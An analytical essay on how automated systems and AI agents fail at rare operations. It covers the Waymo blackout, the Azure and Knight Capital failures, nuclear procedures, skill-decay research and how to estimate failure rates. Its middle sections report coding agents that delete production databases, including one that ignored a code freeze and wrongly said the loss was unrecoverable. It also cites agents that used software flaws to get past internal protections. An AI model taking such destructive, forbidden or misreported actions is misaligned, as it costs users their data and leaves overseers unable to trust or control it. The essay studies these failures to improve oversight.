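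On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. When a car is uncertain, it can also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

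Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a timeline of the afternoon. City agencies added their own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines both sources.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go out. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with dark lights for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
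| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks its route and delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine's route to another fire. |
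| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic, so some had nothing to do with dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

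The main problem was a queue of cars waiting for help from remote staff. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15. If a blackout raises the number to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The system fails because hundreds of cars request help for the same reason at the same time, even though each car recognises a dark traffic light as well as it did the day before and each request is sensible on its own.

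Waymo had set up the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and found that they worked well in smaller outages. Those outages would have been poor tests of the queue, which grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. Delays can also cause further delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that staff may have needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

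The blackout was a rare condition, but it affected one of a taxi's most frequent tasks, crossing junctions. Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, said it was not an edge case because California often loses power. Both points fit Waymo's figures. The cars could handle dark traffic lights well enough to cross thousands of them, but Waymo's staff and procedures had not dealt with a blackout this large.

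Waymo's hotline for emergency services had a similar bottleneck. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

#### What Waymo changed

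Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars with this information no longer need to request help at dark lights.

The change removes the queue by removing a human check. That is probably an improvement if the cars were nearly always right and the check mainly caused delays. But Waymo has not published how often remote staff told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the check provided. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

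The fix depends on Waymo knowing what kind of emergency it faces. Koopman called the blackout a preview of an earthquake. San Francisco's agencies said an earthquake could start gas fires, destroy roads and force an evacuation, and that Waymo would have to move its cars off the routes people needed. Marking a region as blacked out would help with the traffic lights but do little for a car facing a collapsed road with no mobile connection. Koopman recommended mock disaster drills with city officials, and the city asked regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises that scale with fleet size.

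#### What regulators did

California has since required companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allowed local officials to send electronic orders to keep driverless cars out of an emergency area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert lists the emergency provisions as taking effect on 1 July 2026. Work on the rules began before the blackout, with the first public consultation in April 2025, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

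A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for safe operation on public roads. They assessed only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the rules, so they made no finding about what happened in December.

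Unusual conditions still seem to cause problems for the fleet. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power. Unlike the blackout, the fireworks happen on the same date every year. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

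In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a storm expected to bring heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing is a reasonable response to a rare condition that can be forecast. It is less useful for a blackout or an earthquake, which comes without warning, and it leaves the company with no experience of driving in the storm.

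### A leap day and a forgotten piece of code

Conventional software has failed in similar ways for decades, and two cases from 2012 have unusually detailed official reports.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, broke down on 29 February 2012. Microsoft vice president Bill Laing explained the cause in *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012*. When a virtual machine (a simulated computer that customers rent) started up, it created a security certificate valid for one year. The software set the expiry date by adding one to the year, which on that day gave 29 February 2013. That date doesn't exist, so the certificate failed and the machine couldn't start properly.

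Azure's automatic repair system then made the problem worse. After three failed starts, it treated the physical server as broken and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers. The same bug recurred when the machines restarted there, so those servers looked broken too. A safety limit stopped the automatic repairs before the problem spread through whole clusters of servers.

Microsoft's engineers found the bug within hours, but one of their repairs caused a second outage. Seven clusters had been partway through a software update when the first outage began. Rushing to fix them, engineers sent out a package with incompatible network software, which disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including those that had been working.

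Creating a certificate was a common task that failed under a rare condition, the leap day. The emergency update was a rare task, which people had to do quickly and with less testing than usual. The leap day was easier to prepare for, because anyone could have set a test computer's clock to 29 February. An accounting agent could have similar trouble with a leap year, a 53-week financial year or the first close after a change in tax rules, and a firm can test all of these in advance.

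Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission described the cause in an October 2013 order. Knight's order-routing software still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

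Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened, the setting started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer received the signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

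As at Azure, the first attempted repair made the problem worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too. Before the market opened, an automatic system had sent staff 97 emails about an error involving Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

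Copying a new release to a group of servers is routine, so missing one server was a rare failure on a common task. The mistake was so expensive because it activated code that nobody had run for nine years. A firm's accounting system can contain similar code, such as a year-end close script that nobody has run since the last software upgrade. An agent may find the script and run it because the name is right.

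### AI agents during a migration and a code freeze

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs free online courses, was moving a small website to Amazon's cloud with help from Claude Code. He recounts what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file.

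1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform set-up as his course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found an empty list, assumed that nothing existed and began creating everything again.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped it. He asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.
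4. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
5. Claude announced that it would be cleaner to remove the duplicates with Terraform's own destroy command. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it continue.
6. The command deleted the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups went with it.

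Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

The migration was a rare task, and cleaning up after a half-finished migration was even rarer, but each step was ordinary. Using Terraform to delete what Terraform had created is normal practice, and the command could have been right before the state file changed. The agent failed to keep track of what the command would apply to after that change. A person could have made the same mistake, and Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and never fully testing his backups. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop.

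His new safeguards address the rare operation more than the agent's general ability. Agents can no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. The state file is now in shared storage, so it no longer depends on one computer. Every night, an automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. A restore, which he had needed perhaps once in several years, is now a daily task.

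In the best-known agent incident, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had declared the freeze while trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of his trial, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent told him that he could not undo the deletion. He tried anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts.

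The agent routinely worked with databases. The freeze was unusual, but it isn't clear that it contributed to the failure. The agent might have ignored instructions just as often on other days, when doing so would have caused less damage and drawn less attention. Its advice about recovery is a clearer example of a failure on a rare task. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost the data for good.

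Models have improved a great deal since then, but similar incidents continue. In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to erase three months of customer data at PocketOS, a software company, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

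Both cases are hard to classify. Antipov's article is labelled "migration", but programmers use that word both for moving a whole system, which is rare, and for changing a database's layout, which some teams do every week.

The cause of a well-publicised outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 is disputed. The outage happened after engineers used Amazon's Kiro agent to make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

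Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The agent's choice and its permissions could both have contributed, because an agent that chooses a drastic step can do harm only if it has permission to take it. Amazon now requires a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems. Neither account describes the original task well enough to show whether it was rare.

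### Whether to put agents on call

At many companies, engineers take turns being *on call* to respond when a system breaks, often at night. Much of this work is routine, but it also includes the rarest and most serious emergencies. In *On-Call is Now Theatre*, the programmer Boris Tane argues that AI agents can already do most on-call work and should respond first. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could, and call a person only for new problems, passing on the evidence it had collected. Tane has founded a company based on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

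There is a good case for his proposal. Long outages are expensive, and an agent starts work immediately and can read thousands of lines of logs while an engineer is still waking up. A tired engineer who has never seen the problem is not an ideal first responder. An agent that works for many firms could also encounter more emergencies in a month than one engineer does in a career, although it would need some way to learn from them.

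The software engineer Lorin Hochstein replies to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to fix many problems, but he worries about complicated incidents that an agent tries and fails to solve. To be useful, an agent needs permission to act without asking. Its failed repairs then change the system, and people who arrive later have to understand the original fault, everything the agent did, and whatever it is still doing. Hochstein imagines engineers having to fight agents that keep repeating failed repairs.

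Part of this danger predates AI agents. Azure's automatic repairs spread the leap-day bug, and people at Knight spread a fault by hand. Hochstein adds that agents may be harder to predict than people or conventional repair programs. An engineer can usually guess what a colleague would try, and can read the rules of a conventional program. Hochstein cites a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal protections and reach their goal. He thinks that as models become more capable, their behavior will become more complex but not more human.

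He offers this as a prediction and does not describe a case in which an on-call agent made an outage worse. Grigorev's loss is close to such a case, because Claude destroyed the platform while cleaning up an earlier mistake. But Grigorev was directing the agent himself, and although he didn't notice when it replaced the state file, he could follow what had happened once he found out.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can recognise a new problem. Tane's plan works if the agent does so and stops, but works badly if it treats the problem as a familiar one, as Azure's repair system did when it diagnosed a software bug as broken hardware. Success on routine alerts is little evidence that an agent can recognise new problems, because the familiar explanation is usually correct for those alerts.

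Asking a person for help can also fail when many agents ask at once, even if each asks at the right moment. Waymo's cars requested help in uncertain situations, much as Tane wants agents to do, but the blackout put hundreds of cars in such situations on the same afternoon. A failure at a large cloud provider could likewise cause agents at thousands of firms to request help at once, or dozens of agents within one firm to call the same few engineers.

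A firm could adopt part of the plan by letting an agent investigate every alert and collect evidence, but make only repairs that people have tested and can undo. Anything else would need an engineer's approval. This keeps much of the speed that Tane wants and limits how much an agent can change a system before anyone looks at it. Outages would last longer when the right repair needed approval and the engineer took half an hour to respond.

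### The missing denominator

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data-security software, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker being involved. To turn such a count into a failure rate, a researcher would also need to know how many operations agents carried out, including the ones that went well, and what share of failures became public:

Failure rate = reported failures ÷ (operations × share of failures reported)

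Nobody appears to have published either number for migrations, recoveries or year-end closes done by agents. The following figures are invented to show how much this matters.

| | Reported failures | Operations | Share of failures reported | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | 40 | 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Unusual operations, if there were 10,000 | 60 | 10,000 | 60% | 1% |
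| Unusual operations, if there were 100,000 | 60 | 100,000 | 60% | 0.1% |

Given the same incident reports, agents would have failed at unusual operations five times as often as at routine work if there were 10,000 unusual operations, but half as often as at routine work if there were 100,000.

Failures probably become public at very different rates in the two kinds of work, because a deleted database makes a better story than a wrongly entered invoice. Mistakes that are caught early can also go unreported. If Grigorev had caught the second mistake as he caught the first, he would have had a few duplicate servers to remove and probably nothing worth publishing. Companies have reasons to keep quiet too. Waymo at first claimed that its figures on stopped cars were confidential, then released the totals after regulators asked about them.

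Failures can also go unrecorded during emergencies. San Francisco's agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars during the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They consider 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to write everything down. But the public may have been more likely to report a stopped car that evening than on a normal day, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

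The Waymo blackout incident is unusual because its failure rate can be roughly estimated. Even if all 63 known retrievals involved cars that had stopped at dark traffic lights, they would equal less than 1% of the 7,000 crossings. By that measure, the cars did well. For emergency crews, however, the more relevant rate is the proportion of large blackouts in which the fleet blocks emergency vehicles. The public record contains only one blackout on this scale, and the fleet blocked emergency vehicles during it.

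## What is known about people who perform or check rare tasks

People find unusual operations difficult too, so comparing an agent's record on them with perfection would be unfair. People are also the usual check on an agent's work. The nuclear industry has long had special rules for operations its staff seldom carry out, and psychologists have measured how people lose skills they rarely use and overlook things they rarely see.

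### Infrequent operations at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have a formal category called "infrequently performed tests or evolutions". An evolution is a planned change in how the plant is running, such as a slow shutdown. As Lochbaum explains in *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants* (2016), workers who haven't done a task for a long time may have forgotten the steps, or the steps may have changed. They may therefore practise on a simulator or review the procedure in a classroom, and supervisors commonly brief them just before the work starts.

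The US Department of Energy's (DOE) *Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions* (1993) recommends that everyone involved use the briefing before a rare task to discuss what could go wrong and what they would do about it. It also recommends that supervisors confirm that the crew has written guidance and training. DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2010) adds that how detailed a procedure is should depend partly on how often people perform it, as well as on its complexity, the operators' experience and the consequences of a mistake.

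DOE's order doesn't apply to commercial nuclear power plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, issued guidance for these plants on infrequent operations in 1991. It calls for a manager senior to the shift supervisor to oversee the work throughout, and for engineers to review the procedure.

Reactor operators also get a lot of regular practice. At Southern Nuclear (2021), they spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work, which is more time than most firms would give an accountant to practise closing the books.

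Lochbaum, who wrote about nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, believes these measures have reduced mistakes, but he points out that nobody can count the mistakes they prevented. Their failures are much better documented.

### The Millstone test

On 12 February 2011, a crew at Unit 2 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut tested the valves that control steam flow to the main turbine. The plant runs this test every quarter, but crews work rotating shifts, and this one had not done it for many months (Lochbaum, 2011, *Fission Stories #58*). If five crews took turns, each would do a quarterly test only once every 15 months.

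The crew had prepared carefully. Two days earlier, it had successfully completed the test on a full-scale simulator of the control room. Each operator at the controls had a peer checker, a colleague who followed the procedure and confirmed each action. The crew's leader also briefed the crew just before the test.

The operators lowered the reactor's power to 88% and prepared to close the four valves one at a time. Each time, they had to adjust the other three valves to keep the steam flow steady, because drawing more steam from this type of reactor raises its power. According to NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding* (2011), an operator saw the steam pressure at the turbine rise and pressed the INCREASE button instead of DECREASE. When the pressure didn't fall, the operator pressed INCREASE three more times, then DECREASE twice. Lochbaum reports that a peer checker and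 the control room supervisor both watched the first wrong press and thought it was right.

Other people in the room also had a duty to notice that something was wrong. The table summarises NRC's findings about four of them.

| Person | Assigned role | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Senior operator for reactor power | Watch changes in power and do nothing else | Withdrew control rods, which raised power further, and raised the automatic shutdown limits four times |
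| Shift manager | Keep an overview of the whole plant | Ordered the control rods withdrawn and a steam valve reopened, both of which raised power |
| Shift technical adviser | Give the crew engineering advice | Was checking the steps of the valve test instead |
| Senior operator overseeing the test | Keep the safety margin as large as possible | Did not step in |

The last of these roles existed because the plant had classed the test as an infrequent or complex operation.

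Power levelled off at 96% three minutes after the test began. A senior operator, thinking the power was only fluctuating slightly, raised the shutdown limits, which stopped the reactor from shutting itself down. The crew brought the power back down and finished the test about an hour later. The NRC concluded that a shutdown had not been necessary to protect the fuel and rated the event as having low to moderate safety significance.

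Lochbaum points out that nobody made a mistake during the simulator rehearsal, so the checkers never had to catch one. He recommends that instructors tell some operators to reach for the wrong switch, or turn the right switch the wrong way, to see whether the checkers notice. By the same reasoning, a firm that watches its accountant approve a correct trial close does not learn whether the accountant would reject an incorrect one.

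The long gap since the last test was probably not the only cause. The plant's owner, Dominion, concluded that it had failed to correct weaknesses it had already seen in its crews. A crew with these weaknesses might have mishandled even a test it ran every week. NRC's *Millstone Generating Station* (2012) also notes that the test procedure gave no conditions for stopping. In November 2011, power rose unexpectedly during a valve test at Millstone's Unit 3, and Dominion classed this as a repeat of the earlier event.

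In March 2003, the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey wrote a new procedure for an unusual, slow shutdown. It required the crew to shut the reactor down at once if power rose unexpectedly, but the crew didn't know this. INPO's *Reactivity Events During Performance of an Infrequently Performed Test or Evolution* (2003) found that neither the simulator session nor the briefing had covered the rule. Staff had used the simulator session to work on the unfinished procedure, so the crew never practised the final version. On the night of the shutdown, power rose unexpectedly twice, the second time from 6.5% to 13.5%, and the crew carried on both times.

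### How skills fade without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), a meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combines 189 results from 53 articles on how much skill people lose without practice. Researchers in these experiments trained people in a task, then tested them again after a period without practice.

People's scores barely fell on the day of training, but after more than a year without practice they had fallen by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person would then score lower than about 92% of people did just after training.

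People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demanded accuracy than at those that demanded speed. A year-end close is a mental task that demands accuracy, so skill at it may fade relatively quickly. However, daily bookkeeping keeps an accountant in practice for much of the close, so the loss should be greatest for the steps that occur only at year-end.

A study of airline pilots found a similar difference between mental and physical skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom did so in their jobs. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising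 failed instruments, so a test of hand-flying alone would have underestimated how much skill they had lost.

### Missing errors that seldom appear

Skilled reviewers can also miss errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects, as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. They changed only how often a tool was present.

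| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People miss more targets in visual searches when the targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. When people searched pictures for tools that rarely appeared, they gave up sooner and answered "no" more readily. Later experiments by Wolfe's team, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), suggested that people could still tell the pictures apart as well as before but required stronger evidence to answer "yes". As a result, they also raised fewer false alarms.

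In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that people often miss rare targets because they get into the habit of pressing "no" and sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. When people could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), Michael Van Wert and colleagues found that it remained in harder searches, including one through images of luggage, so hasty button presses explain only part of it.

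*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) describes the best test with professionals. Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's breast cancer screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. With only 50 cancers, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the higher miss rate when cancer was rare matches the laboratory results.

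David Gur and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003). They varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in how accurately radiologists read them. Their measure of accuracy combined performance at every level of caution, so it would not have detected readers who only became less willing to call an image abnormal. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible.

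If reviewing an agent's work resembles these searches, then as the agent improves, its reviewer will miss a larger share of the errors but fewer errors in total. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 invoices and misses errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If 10% of the invoices are wrong, the reviewer misses 160 of the 1,000 errors. If the agent improves so that only 1% are wrong, the reviewer misses 30 of 100. A 90% drop in the agent's errors therefore reduces the number the reviewer misses by about 81%.

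The low-prevalence effect depends on errors being rare, and they aren't rare when an agent gets four closes in ten wrong. The danger is that the reviewer doesn't know this rate and, after eleven months of approving invoices that were nearly always right, may expect the same of the close. Telling reviewers how often the agent fails at each type of task might help, but in the 2007 experiments several attempts to make people more cautious failed. Short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback after each answer did work, and the improvement lasted into later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

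### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In the industrial control rooms she described, operators were left to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong.

An operator who has only watched a process for months is out of practice, but taking over requires more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally. Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited earlier research in which people could not pay close attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

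If a company automated decisions because a computer can consider more information than a person, or do so faster, a person can't properly check each one. They can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, much like an accountant who reviews a finished balance sheet without following the thousands of entries behind it.

Bainbridge also warned that an automated plant's early success could be misleading, because its first supervisors had learned the process by running it by hand and their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, in which people rarely step in, might need the most spending on operator training.

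She argues from industrial experience and reports no experiment of her own. The pilot study supports her claim about lost skills, at least for mental skills. Her argument doesn't imply that automation makes a system worse overall, which depends on how good the machine is and how much skill the reviewer has lost. The following invented figures show how the overall effect can change.

| Who does the close | Closes done wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Closes left wrong |
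|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant alone | 5% | – | 5% |
| Agent, with a reviewer in practice | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| Agent, with a reviewer out of practice | 10% | 40% | 6% |

The agent is unchanged and performs equally well in the last two rows. The firm gains from the agent at first, but later does worse than it did without the agent.

### Skill loss among people who work with AI

Evidence that this happens with AI is recent and still limited. The best-known study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The study covers only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

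Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the highlights and searched less carefully without them. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did 74% more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), and tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. If the AI did cause the decline, it did so within three months, among doctors who were still doing the procedure regularly.

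In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The group that had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

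The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would persist over months of work. It does suggest how Bainbridge's second generation of operators might arise, because a trainee who has only approved an agent's closes may never learn to do one.

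*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, is a case study that comes closer to the hypothetical firm. It describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that handled fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The loss of skill became apparent only when the firm stopped using the software and its staff struggled to do the work themselves. The study covers only one firm and conventional software, but it shows that such a loss can go unnoticed for years in a business that checks its figures carefully.

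### What carries over to agents

If a firm uses the same model in the same harness two Decembers in a row, the model's weights don't change in between. The research on skill decay in people therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to get worse at an annual task through lack of use, or to assume it was good at the task to begin with.

The agent's instructions can go out of date, which is the other problem Lochbaum describes for nuclear workers. DOE requires operators to stop work and tell management when they can't carry out a procedure as written. A firm could give its agent the same rule, so that it would stop and report an instruction to open a menu that no longer exists. But the rule wouldn't prevent the agent from following an instruction that can still be carried out but is now wrong, such as posting a balance to an account the firm has since set aside for another purpose.

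Finding that kind of mistake requires someone who understands the task to go through the instructions. DOE calls for periodic reviews that include a walkthrough, in which an expert follows the steps on real or simulated equipment. It also asks procedure writers to record the reason for each key step, so that nobody later removes the step by accident. Such a record could also help an agent notice when the reason for a step no longer applies.

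The mistake at Hope Creek should be easier to avoid with an agent than with a crew. A firm can put the stopping conditions in the instructions the agent reads on every run, though it still has to test whether the agent obeys them. The person supervising the run also needs to know the conditions. At Hope Creek, the test manager had been given the job only at the start of the shift and had not read the procedure thoroughly.

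Some firms may prefer to have a second agent check the first, because an agent doesn't get bored and can check every entry. But at Millstone, the operator, the checker and the supervisor all believed that the wrong direction was correct. Two agents built on the same model, with the same instructions, could easily make the same mistake. Planting a few errors would show whether the second agent catches them, as it would with a human checker.

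A human reviewer's loss of practice is harder to fix. An approval gate works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad result, and an accountant who has spent a few years approving an agent's closes may no longer be able to. Reviewers can also become overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff did in the blackout. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. An accountant could prepare one part of each close without the agent, then compare it with the agent's version. If the firm also rehearses the close with its agent, it can add some wrong entries to the results and see whether the accountant finds them.

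## Estimating failure rates when a task seldom occurs

To decide how closely to supervise an agent on a rare task, a firm needs at least a rough idea of how often the agent gets it wrong. Ordinary records contain too few attempts to show this. Extra trials help, but how much depends on how the firm chooses them.

### Random audits and separate tests

Suppose the hypothetical firm audits 500 of the year's 10,000 tasks, chosen at random. Ten of the 10,000 are rare. The audit has a 95% chance of missing each one, so its chance of missing all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the agent got four of the ten wrong, the audit has only a 19% chance of including at least one of those failures.

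A larger audit is an expensive solution. The firm would have to audit about 2,600 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten rare tasks, and 9,500 to have the same chance of including the year-end close.

*Stratified testing* means testing each class of task separately, with a set number of trials for each. The firm could rehearse the close ten times in a copy of its accounting system. If the agent fails 40% of the time, ten independent rehearsals have a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of producing at least one failure, though lower failure rates are harder to detect.

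| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 10 rehearsals | Chance of a failure in 30 rehearsals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |

Ten rehearsals will usually expose an agent that is bad at the close, but they do little to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 1% one.

The table assumes the rehearsals are independent. Suppose instead that the agent always fails if the firm has reorganised its accounts during the year, which happens in 40% of years, and never fails otherwise. Ten rehearsals on one year's accounts would then all succeed or all fail, and the firm would have a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Rehearsing on ten different sets of accounts would avoid this.

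Agents' failures do cluster in this way. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2% of the tasks. It actually did so on 25%, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. In the paper's own tests of ten open models, repeated runs also violated the independence assumption.

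### The rule of three

A run of successes puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p, its chance of succeeding in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

The approximation is slightly too high when n is small. After ten clean trials, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

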